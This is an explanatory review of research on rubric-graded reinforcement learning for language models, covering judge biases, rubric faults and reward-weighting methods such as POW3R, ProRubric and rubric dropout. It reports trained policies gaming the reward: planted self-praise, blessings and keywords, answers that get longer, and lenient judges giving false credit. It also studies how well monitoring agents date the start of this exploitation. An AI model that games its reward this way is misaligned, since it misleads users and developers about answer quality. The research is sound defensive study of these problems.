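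One study trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, the latter made up of instruction-following tasks. It included four runs per dataset, each with a bonus for a different feature: particular words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed structure. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. It didn't learn to add blessings on VerInstruct or the fixed structure on HealthBench, perhaps because those features rarely occur there.

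The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the bonus added enough to the average reward and the feature appeared in enough of the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds for these two conditions and used the most common result. To check whether people can recognise the features reliably, five of the researchers independently labelled 120 answers without knowing which training step each came from. All five agreed on 85 of them.

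They then tested whether a detector could find the starting point from the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores alone. Their detector is a language model agent that can read the logs and run analyses. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what the policy is exploiting, and narrows down when the behaviour began. The table compares it with a general coding agent that used the same model, Qwen3.5-plus.

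| Feature that earned the bonus | Dataset | Exploitation began (step) | Detector's estimate | General coding agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | HealthBench | 68 | 75 | 91 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 86 | 96 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 132 | 220 |
| Fixed structure | VerInstruct | 301 | 383 | 341 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 454 | 474 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 482 | 490 |

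The detector was off by 20 steps on average and the coding agent by 33. Most of the detector's error came from the run with the fixed structure, where the behaviour emerged gradually and the 12 threshold combinations dated it anywhere from step 301 to step 443. A simpler monitor, which examined three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps without comparing steps, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. Showing it the scores as well did not reduce the misses. A monitor apparently needs to compare answers from different steps to catch a gradual change in style.

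All six runs in this comparison contained exploitation, so the results show how well the detectors identify when it began, but not how often they would raise a false alarm in a healthy run. The planted features are also easy to search for, but the judge errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found most often, such as giving credit when an answer meets only half of a two-part requirement, leave no characteristic phrase in the answer.

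CHERRL also suggests which biases a policy will exploit first. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each feature correlated with good answers in the first 60 steps. Within each dataset, the policy exploited the more strongly correlated features sooner. With only three runs per dataset, this order could be a coincidence. If the pattern holds more generally, a judge's preference for long answers would be among the first biases a policy exploits, since longer answers are often more complete.

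A developer can use the same idea to test a monitoring system by adding a known bias to the judge in an extra training run. That run would probably have to be long, because two of the biases went unexploited for more than 450 steps.

### Comparing answers without the rubric

An evaluator has to read the answers without the rubric to find a quality that the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues found a large decline this way, using three judge models that compared each pair of answers in both orders, since judges may favour whichever answer comes first.

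Judge models can have the same weaknesses in this comparison as they do in training. In CHERRL, the policy that learned to praise itself on VerInstruct scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without a planted bias. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a model compares whole answers, by 10.5 to 8.5, so a developer who relied on Arena-Hard would have chosen the policy that was worse at following instructions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge model favours some of the behaviour that the bonus encouraged.

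Human readers are the best protection against biases that judge models share. A small sample can detect a large decline. If readers prefer the untrained model's answer in 78% of 50 pairs, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true preference is closer to 55%, the developer needs about 380 pairs for a margin of five points.

The readers should not know which answer came from the trained policy. They should describe any faults in their own words before they see a list of qualities, since a list directs their attention to what its author expected. The developer can then group the complaints and check whether each group has a matching criterion. If several readers say they can't find the main advice and no criterion covers this, the rubric has a gap.

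Human review is the most expensive check per answer because medical answers need readers who can recognise errors. Readers can also disagree about what they want, so the developer should choose readers who resemble the intended users and ask experts to check accuracy separately.

### Auditing the rubrics before training

Experts can use similar open-ended comments to find faults in the rubrics themselves. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a list of common faults called RIFT. In the first round of its development, three experts wrote free comments on rubrics, and a language model proposed categories for the experts to revise. After four rounds and 85 rubrics, the list had nine types of failure. The examples below are invented for the chest-pain prompt.

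| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The answer is clear and reassuring", with no explanation of either word |
| Ungrounded verification | "The aspirin dose is correct", with no dose given |
| Several requirements in one | "Urges assessment, lists warning signs and explains exertion" |
| Missing criterion | Nothing about brevity |
| Too rigid | "Has a section titled 'When to call an ambulance'" |
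| Redundant criteria | "Lists warning signs" and "Names symptoms that need urgent help" |
| Hackable | "Mentions at least ten symptoms" |
| Misaligned | "Recommends an exercise plan" |
| Miscalibrated weights | Five points for explaining exertion and one for urging assessment |

Real rubrics can have several of these faults at once. *Rubric Dropout* reproduces a rubric from its medical training data for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The rubric has 16 criteria. One requires two synonyms for the condition to appear at least twice each, and another requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". Four reward an anatomical explanation, which wasn't part of the question. Only two reward a brief or focused answer, and most of the other 14 reward adding something. A reader could have predicted from this rubric, before training, that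 answers would become longer.

Reading thousands of rubrics takes too long, so Aich and colleagues tested whether a program could find the faults. They calculate 17 numbers, or signals, for each rubric. One of them comes from five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.5, who vote on whether each criterion is essential to the task. If $n$ of $N$ experts vote yes, the criterion's content validity ratio is

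$$\frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

This signal is 1 if all the votes are yes, −1 if none are, and 0.6 if four out of five are. Other signals measure how closely the criteria match the task's objectives, how evenly they cover those objectives, and how many criteria nearly repeat each other.

To test the signals, the researchers took 60 rubrics written by experts for professional and programming tasks. They applied eight of the nine faults to each rubric, one at a time, usually by altering half the criteria. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the fault from the resulting changes in the 17 signals. It was right 75.0% of the time on tasks it had not seen, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Most of its errors came from two pairs of similar faults, and counting each pair as one fault raised its accuracy to 89.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, asked to name the fault directly, was right 56.7% of the time.

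The comparison favours the classifier because it used the difference between each damaged rubric and the undamaged original, while Claude saw only one version and also had to recognise rubrics with no fault. A developer with a new rubric has no perfect original to compare it with. This matters most for missing criteria. In the experiment, deleting half of a rubric's criteria produced an obvious drop in their number, but a new rubric has no earlier count that would reveal what its author left out. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that diagnosing a new rubric would require typical values from many other rubrics.

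Claude would also be a poor substitute for a human auditor. It recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, and it identified none of the 60 rubrics with ungrounded verification.

Weights are easier to audit because they are already numbers. GPT-5.5 played five experts, who voted on how essential each criterion was. Their votes varied between criteria on 48 expert-written rubrics, and 10 of these rubrics tended to give more weight to the criteria that the simulated experts considered less essential. Since all five experts were the same model, this means only that the human authors disagreed with one model, and either could be wrong.

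Another measure is the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one essential criterion. If A, B and D are the essential criteria in the chest-pain rubric, an answer that fails only B keeps 11 of 14 points, or 79%. The average for the 60 expert rubrics was 95%. Long rubrics produce high values automatically, since failing one of 20 equally weighted criteria removes only 5% of the score. This is still a concern, because a policy then loses little by neglecting any single requirement, however important.

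Aich and colleagues show that planted defects can leave measurable traces. They did not train a policy on any of these rubrics, so their study does not show that repairing such defects would prevent a quality from declining.

### An order for a limited budget

A developer who can't afford every check could use this order, which starts with the cheap checks that can prevent a problem and leaves the expensive ones until there is a reason to run them:

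1. **Read a sample of rubrics.** For about 50 prompts, list what a good answer needs before looking at the rubric, then look for needs that have no criterion. Add up the weight for each quality and repair the gaps.
2. **Test the judge before training.** Have several candidate judges and a stronger model grade a few hundred answers from the untrained policy. When Mahmoud and colleagues did this, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90.4% of medical verdicts, almost as many as its much larger sibling. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 61.9% and gave false credit in 37.1% of its verdicts. Model size is therefore a poor guide to accuracy.
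3. **Save answers to a fixed set of prompts during training.** Track their length and each quality's pass rate. Add the self-internalization gap if there is enough computing power, but treat a peak as a reason to look more closely, not as proof that training should stop.
4. **Compare the untrained and trained answers without the rubric.** Use judge models from different companies on about 100 prompts, and have people read about 50 pairs. Ask about individual qualities as well as the overall preference. This comes before regrading because it can reveal harm from either the judge or the rubric.
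5. **If the answers got worse, regrade them with a stronger judge.** Start with the first, middle and last checkpoints, and fill in the others only if the two judges diverge. If the stronger judge's rubric score rose too, the rubric is the likelier cause. If it stalled or fell, ask people to review some of the disputed verdicts before replacing the judge.
6. **Plant a fault in a trial run.** The cost makes sense mainly for a team that will use the same monitoring system for many runs.

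## Does redirecting the training signal repair the neglect?

Redirecting the training signal repairs part of the neglect. Several methods change how the judge's verdicts become a reward, or create contrast where there was none. Some of them raise scores on outside benchmarks and slow the decline of neglected qualities, but in the studies that tracked such a quality closely, it still declined.

These methods also test whether a quality suffers because it gets too little of the training signal. If it does, giving it more should improve that quality in particular. A higher total score is weaker evidence, because the total can rise while the neglected quality stays the same.

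### Giving some criteria more weight

Tyagi and colleagues propose POW3R, which favours criteria with more contrast. Every category of criteria, such as truthfulness or style, gets an equal share of the reward. Within a category, POW3R multiplies each criterion's weight by

$$\alpha_j = \frac12 + \frac12\cdot\frac{\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}}{\text{weighted average of this root over the category}}$$

and keeps the factor between 0.67 and 1.5. After each pass through the training data, the factor moves a fifth of the way towards its new value, so one unusual group has little effect.

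If the four chest-pain criteria form a single category, the factors for A and D drop to 0.67 and those for B and C rise to 1.5. The advantages stay the same because A and D already had no influence and B and C keep the same ratio, so the signal shares of B and C remain 80% and 20%. POW3R makes a difference only when it changes the balance between criteria that vary, or when the rubric has several categories. In the earlier example with equal category weights, a lone style criterion got four times the signal of an accuracy criterion because a saturated criterion took up half of the accuracy category. POW3R would reduce that to about two times.

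*CompoWorld* instead gives unmet criteria more weight, setting each criterion's weight to 0.01 plus the share of answers in the group that fail it. The paper's criteria have no other weights, but a developer could multiply this factor by the weights in a rubric. In the chest-pain group, that would cut the signal share of B, the warning signs that nearly every answer lists, from 80% to 22%. The share of C, the explanation of exertion that half the answers lack, would rise from 20% to 78%. D, the aspirin advice, would still get nothing, because every answer fails it and no weight can create a difference between them. If one of the answers that met A, B and C then gave correct aspirin advice, D's share would rise to 89%, compared with 54% under the ordinary weights.

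Yazdani and colleagues use their item response estimate of an answer's quality as the reward, instead of the sum of its points. Two answers with the same number of points can therefore receive different rewards, and criteria with low discrimination have little effect on the reward.

### When the contrast comes from the judge

A criterion has the most contrast when half of the answers pass, and a judge that guesses will pass about half of them. Favouring contrast can therefore favour the criteria that the judge is least able to assess. The following invented figures compare two kinds of noise. In the first, every answer meets criterion A, but the judge wrongly fails 5% of them. In the second, there are two equally weighted criteria. The judge guesses on one and is accurate on the other, which 14 of 16 answers pass.

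| Rule | Signal share of criterion A, all of it noise | Signal share of the guessed criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 49% | 70% |
| POW3R, single category | 36% | 77% |
| Weights multiplied by the share of failures | 5% | 97% |

Both rules reduce noise on criteria that nearly every answer passes but increase it on criteria that the judge can't assess. POW3R's limits on the factor keep the increase small. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent bias in the verdicts also affects where their method sends the signal. Favouring unmet criteria is risky with a lenient judge, because one false credit on a criterion that every answer fails would receive a very high weight. This is less of a concern in *CompoWorld*, where programs check the final state of each task instead of a judge model.

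An item response reward should handle guessing better, since random verdicts are unrelated to the rest of the pattern. Yazdani and colleagues tested this by deliberately corrupting verdicts and comparing the advantages with those from clean verdicts. When they corrupted a fixed 30% of the criteria, the item response reward stayed closer to the clean advantages than a plain sum, POW3R or DIVA, which weights graded scores by their variance. The plain sum did slightly better when errors affected all criteria equally, or when the judge was more lenient towards longer answers. Leniency towards length is among the biases most likely to matter in rubric training. For these tests the researchers fitted the criterion parameters to each rubric separately, instead of using the network that predicts them during training.

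### What reweighting achieved

Tyagi and colleagues compared POW3R with a plain weighted sum and with equal category weights alone, averaging three runs for each. Only the reward differed between the three methods. The HealthBench scores are percentages on its hard subset.

| Policy | Untrained | Weighted sum | Equal categories | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
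| Qwen3-8B | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

Across these runs and three more on the image questions, equal category weights account for nearly half of POW3R's gain over the plain sum, and favouring contrast accounts for the rest.

POW3R had the best result in 24 of 30 comparisons. Eighteen of the 30 used outside benchmarks for models that read images, and POW3R had the best result in 14 of those, each time by less than a point. The other 12 used the same kinds of rubrics as training, and their judge, GPT-5.4-mini, came from the same family as the training judge. If the two judges share a bias, a policy that exploited it during training would also have scored well in the evaluation.

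*Rubric Dropout* reports that POW3R did worse than no intervention when scored by a stronger judge from another company. The policy was Qwen3-8B, trained on medical prompts. Over the last 200 steps, POW3R scored 27.0% on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 28.2% for the plain sum, and its overclaim fraction was higher (42.2% against 40.4%). The researchers suggest that favouring contrast may add pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to game.

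That test was a single run of a reduced version of POW3R, though. The rubrics had no categories, so the part of the method that balances categories did nothing, and the researchers recalculated the factors for every group without smoothing them. The result is a reason for caution about contrast weighting with a weak judge, but it doesn't refute the full method.

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with each of four rewards, using GPT-5.5 as the judge and the same data and settings. The table gives the average share of rubric points earned across four datasets.

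| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 70.0 |
| DIVA | 73.1 |
| Weighted sum | 73.8 |
| POW3R | 74.7 |
| Item response | 75.5 |

Here POW3R beat the plain sum, perhaps because the judge was better, but DIVA did not. Each reward had only one run, so the smaller differences could be chance. The item response reward's advantage also disappeared on other policies. Its share of criteria met was 0.2 points below the plain sum's on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points above it on Llama-3.1-8B.

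Policies trained with the item response reward scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than those trained with the plain sum on most groups of harder criteria in medicine and science. They also wrote shorter answers in all 12 combinations of policy and dataset. On HealthBench and ResearchQA, which were outside the training data, the gain was only 0.1 to 0.7 points. The method assumes a single underlying quality, so a conciseness criterion that thorough answers tend to fail would have almost no influence on the reward.

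The evidence for *CompoWorld*'s rule is one pair of training curves. On an evaluation set, the reweighted run scored about 0.63 at the start, against 0.68 for the ordinary run, and 0.76 at the end, against 0.67. If both runs started from the same model, the initial gap must come from chance or a difference in scoring, and either could also explain part of the final gap.

The paper's large gains on outside benchmarks mostly came from an earlier stage, in which the model imitated successful examples. Reinforcement learning added 1.2 points on average across eight benchmarks. On AutomationBench, the share of tasks completed in full was 32.67% before reinforcement learning and 32.33% after, although the reward was designed to encourage full completion. The researchers don't report benchmark results for an unweighted run, so we can't tell whether the reweighting contributed to the 1.2-point gain.

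### Giving each quality an equal share

Reweighting single criteria doesn't ensure that a thinly covered quality gets more signal. Xia and colleagues address this with Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation, which compares the answers separately on each quality dimension. It has three steps:

1. Calculate each answer's score on every dimension that the rubric covers.
2. Within the rollout group, subtract each dimension's mean and divide by its standard deviation.
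3. Average the results with equal weights, then standardise this average to get the advantage.

The second step is essential. Suppose a rubric has ten one-point criteria about coverage and one about style, all independent and each met by half of the answers. Three ways of combining them give very different signal shares:

| Method | Coverage | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 91% | 9% |
| Average of the two dimension scores | 9% | 91% |
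| Average after standardising each dimension | 50% | 50% |

The simple average reverses the imbalance, so the dimension with the fewest criteria dominates. The coverage score combines ten verdicts and stays close to its mean, while the style score can only be 0 or 1 and varies widely. Standardising the scores before averaging them gives both dimensions the same spread.

The training results on chat prompts match this arithmetic. Over the last 200 steps, the policy trained with the ordinary reward averaged 67.41% on Arena-Hard. The policy trained with standardised dimensions averaged 72.46%, which is 5.05 points higher, and the one trained with a simple average of dimension scores averaged 64.76%, which is 2.65 points lower. The three runs had the same set-up, so their scores are directly comparable, and Arena-Hard doesn't use the training rubrics, so it provides an outside check. However,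 each condition appears to have had only one run.

The method also did better than the ordinary reward on other benchmarks, gaining 3.60 points on ResearchQA and 8.99 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. GPQA has an answer key, so a lenient judge can't have inflated that result. In medicine, the gain on HealthBench was only 1.92 points. This smaller gain fits the explanation, because the medical rubrics spread their weight more evenly over the dimensions and so left the method less imbalance to correct.

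Slower training can't explain the gains, because the total rubric reward rose almost equally fast with both methods. Among the neglected qualities, scores on conciseness criteria stayed higher late in training, and the residuals for style and factual reliability fell less steeply, as expected.

When the reward balanced the dimensions, average answer length on Arena-Hard rose 37% between steps 400 and 600, from 3,279 to 4,496. Under the ordinary reward, it rose 38%, from 3,744 to 5,180. Balancing the dimensions seems to have shortened answers without slowing their growth over this period.

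Giving each dimension an equal share doesn't correct imbalances within a dimension. Conciseness criteria carry only a third of the weight within communication style, which may be why the improvement was limited. Standardising can also magnify the judge's errors. If all the answers meet the only safety criterion in a rubric and the judge wrongly fails one answer, safety counts as much in that group as any other dimension. Equal shares are also a value judgement, since they override the rubric author's view that one quality matters more than another.

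In the runs by Tyagi and colleagues, equal category weights should have raised style's share of the training signal several times over on prompts with style criteria, yet the final style score was close to the one under the plain sum. A larger weight can't help when all the answers to a prompt have the same fault.

### Using preferences for qualities that the rubric omits

Balancing the rubric's dimensions does not help a quality that has no criteria. Xia and colleagues try to fill this gap with a reward model trained on people's choices between answers. Such a model may respond to clarity or brevity even if the rubric mentions neither. But much of its score overlaps with the rubric score, so adding it directly would reward the same qualities twice.

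They therefore add the reward model's score as the last dimension and use whitening to remove the part that the rubric dimensions predict. Suppose two answers to the chest-pain question meet the same criteria, but the reward model scores the shorter one higher. Their rubric scores are the same, so the whole difference remains in the residual and favours the shorter answer.

| Reward | Arena-Hard, average over the last 200 steps |
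|---|---|
| Rubric only | 67.41% |
| Preference model only | 77.08% |
| Sum of the two | 78.12% |
| Standardised dimensions plus preference | 78.13% |
| Whitened dimensions plus residual preference | 79.58% |

Most of the improvement came from using a preference model, while removing the overlap added about 1.5 points. Arena-Hard measures which answer a judge model prefers, so it favours a policy trained on preferences. The researchers report no conciseness scores or answer lengths for these runs, so the result doesn't show that the method restored the omitted qualities.

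The residual also keeps any bias of the reward model that the rubric doesn't predict. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident wording or tidy formatting regardless of quality, the policy learns to produce them. The researchers tested the method only on chat, because they had no ready-made preference models for medicine or science.

### Changing the criteria at every step

*Rubric Dropout* removes a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step, without changing the weights. At least three criteria always remain, and every answer in a group is scored on the same ones, so their rewards stay comparable. This is meant to reduce what a policy gains from a trick that satisfies one criterion, since that criterion often doesn't count.

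Dropout multiplies every criterion's contribution by the same factor on average, but when GRPO then standardises the rewards, some of the signal shifts towards the weaker criteria. Suppose one of the four criteria in the chest-pain group drops out at random. If A or D drops out, B still provides 80% of the signal and C 20%. If B drops out, C provides all of it, and vice versa. Averaged over the four cases, B's share falls from 80% to 65% and C's rises from 20% to 35%.

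With Qwen3-8B, the stronger judge's scores were as follows, averaged over the last 200 of 600 steps:

| Share of criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

The best scores during training were about the same with and without dropout in medicine, and slightly higher with it in science. Dropout's main effect was to slow the later decline, though it didn't prevent it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half of the criteria dropped. The gap remained when the researchers extended the runs to two passes through the data. A medical run with 60% dropout ended with a slightly lower score than the one without dropout, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover every aspect of a good answer.

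The gains were uneven across qualities. At the end of the medical run, the stronger judge's pass rate for accounting for the person's context was 44.0% with half of the criteria dropped and 31.3% without dropout. For communication, it was 35.9% with dropout and 35.4% without. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the same dropout rate raised the pass rate for communication by about three points and barely raised the one for context. Dropout doesn't target any particular quality, so this inconsistency isn't surprising.

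Rubrics often repeat the same requirement in several criteria, which weakens dropout. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each is dropped independently half of the time, all three are absent only one time in eight. A variant groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so the requirement disappears half of the time. The reported gains over ordinary dropout range from 0.8 to 2.8 points.

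The largest of these gains also shows how much scores can vary between runs. For the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, the researchers ran each version twice. Ordinary dropout scored 26.2% in the first run and 23.1% in the second, while the grouped version scored 25.1% and 25.9%. The reported gain of 2.8 points is the difference between the second runs, but the averages differ by less than one point. The second run with ordinary dropout was no better than the run without dropout, which scored 23.2%. Differences of one or two points elsewhere in these experiments could therefore be chance, though the seven-point gain in science is less likely to be.

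Xia and colleagues partly replicated the dropout result. In their own runs, they used dropout as a comparison, and it beat the ordinary reward on all four benchmarks by 1.3 to 4.2 points. Standardising the dimensions clearly beat dropout on chat and science and roughly matched it on medicine. A developer could use both methods, but none of these studies tested the combination.

### Requiring criteria to hold together

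*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes *ProRubric*, a method that stops easy criteria from making up for hard ones in the same group. Before training, a model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups, such as one for ruling out emergencies and one for what the patient should do next. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels that credit if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care.

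If the criteria in a group are independent, the chance of earning the group's weight is the product of their pass rates. With pass rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the chance is 0.081. Raising the hard criterion from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.081, while raising an easy one from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.009. The same improvement is therefore worth nine times as much on the hard criterion as on an easy one. In a weighted sum with equal weights, it would be worth the same on either.

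However, one unreachable criterion removes the signal from its whole group. If A, B and D form a group in the chest-pain rubric, no answer earns the group's reward, because none gives correct aspirin advice. Only C, the least important criterion, still provides a signal, so the policy no longer learns to list warning signs.

The medical results with Qwen3-4B, averaged over three runs, show how much effect the grouping had. Appropriateness is again the score on the physicians' criteria, so it is an outside check.

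| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall mark for the original rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

ProRubric recovered 38% of the appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost, and coverage also rose. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached 45.8, compared with 29.5 for the weighted sum. It also slowed the early collapse. In retrained models, appropriateness under ProRubric was still 50.3 after 50 steps, compared with 35.9 under the weighted sum, but it had fallen to 35.3 by the end of training.

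Partial credit worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did a single overall mark for the unchanged rubric, so the improvement did not depend on strict grouping. In all three versions, no criterion earns points entirely by itself. A judge that gives one mark to a whole answer or group may also detect faults that no criterion names, which would help with qualities the rubric omits.

Each alternative has a drawback. With a single group, about two thirds of rollout groups had identical rewards and so gave no training signal. With an overall mark, the training records contain no verdicts on individual criteria, so a developer can no longer see which ones the policy neglects.

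ProRubric also still rewards a policy for writing more, because the group scores are added together. The trained policy's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. When judges compared answers without a rubric, they disagreed about whether the trained policy was better than the untrained one. They more clearly preferred ProRubric to the weighted sum. With both policies limited to the same number of tokens, ProRubric won 83% of the decided comparisons in medicine and 79% in science.

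ProRubric's results outside its target were mixed. Training with the weighted sum lowered the smaller model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with an answer key, from 65.2% to 62.6%, while training with ProRubric left it nearly unchanged at 65.1%. On ResearchQA, which rewards breadth, ProRubric did slightly worse than the weighted sum.

Scores from different papers don't show which method is best. The untrained Qwen3-4B scores 61.75% on Arena-Hard in the experiments by Xia and colleagues but 12.9% in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The evaluations must differ in some important way, so a five-point gain in one isn't comparable to a five-point gain in the other.

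### Creating signal where there is none

Reweighting, balancing and dropout all rely on the verdicts that the policy's answers already receive, so they are not enough when every answer meets a criterion or every answer fails it. RuACT uses finer criteria in the first case and guidance in the second.

In the chest-pain example, every answer advises urgent assessment, but some do so much earlier than others. A finer criterion could require the advice to appear in the first sentence. If 6 of the 16 answers do this, the criterion restores contrast between the answers and rewards something a frightened reader needs. RuACT's test with an independent judge suggests that such differences are common.

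The new criterion's weight needs to be chosen carefully, because the criterion gets 83% of the signal in this group if it takes over A's five points, but 16% if it has one point. Finer criteria can also make neglect worse. A saturated criterion stops drawing signal, which leaves more for other qualities. Splitting it into finer requirements draws signal back to a quality the model already handles well, so splitting makes sense only where the remaining differences matter to the reader.

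For unreachable criteria, guidance means telling the policy what is missing while it produces some of its training answers. This can work, since the untrained model in RuACT's test usually met a requirement once the prompt named it. The policy then has to learn to include the point without the hint, because users won't supply one. Guidance also can't provide knowledge the policy lacks. If the policy doesn't know the exceptions to the aspirin advice, a hint may lead it to invent some, and a lenient judge may accept them.

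*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested RuscaRL, a related method that uses the rubric to guide the policy while it generates training answers but still adds up the verdicts. With Qwen3-4B, RuscaRL scored 31.9% on HealthBench, the same as the ordinary weighted sum, and appropriateness fell just as far. Guidance can help a policy find answers it would otherwise miss, but it doesn't change how the reward scores them.

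CriPO uses self-distillation to strengthen criteria that the model fails to learn from the group's total reward. In self-distillation, a model learns from its own output under better conditions, for example with the rubric in view. This can give each token its own signal, even when all the rewards in a group are the same. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a different version, in which the same model acts as a teacher that can see the rubric. With Qwen3-4B, this version averaged 36.6 over seven benchmarks, below the untrained model's 39.2. That run had a smaller budget for generating answers than the others, so the comparison isn't like for like, and the result is weak evidence about CriPO itself.

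Other methods add new criteria during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) derives them by comparing pairs of answers. This can add a criterion for a quality the rubric omitted, for instance if a comparison shows that one answer makes its main advice hard to find. If all the policy's current answers are too long, comparing them with each other won't reveal the problem, but comparing them with the untrained model's answers might. The new criteria also inherit any bias of the model that makes the comparison.

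*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* proposes RACE, which retrains the rubric writer when rewards stop varying. RACE produced fewer tied groups than a fixed schedule, but new criteria can prevent ties by testing trivial details, so fewer ties don't show that the training signal reached a neglected quality.

A developer can also supply signal directly by training the policy to imitate good answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with example answers published alongside the medical rubrics. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model and 36.8 with ProRubric. The 4-billion-parameter model also scored 35.1% on HealthBench, slightly more than with ProRubric. The policy can learn from an example how to give correct aspirin advice, even if it has never done so, and how to stop once it has said enough.

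Imitation lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA Diamond from 42.9% to 31.0%, whereas ProRubric raised it to 50.0%. The imitating policy also depends on the quality of its examples, which someone has to write or generate. The imitation result still shows that neither the medical prompts nor the model's size prevented appropriate answers, and that the loss of appropriateness came from how reinforcement learning used the rubrics.
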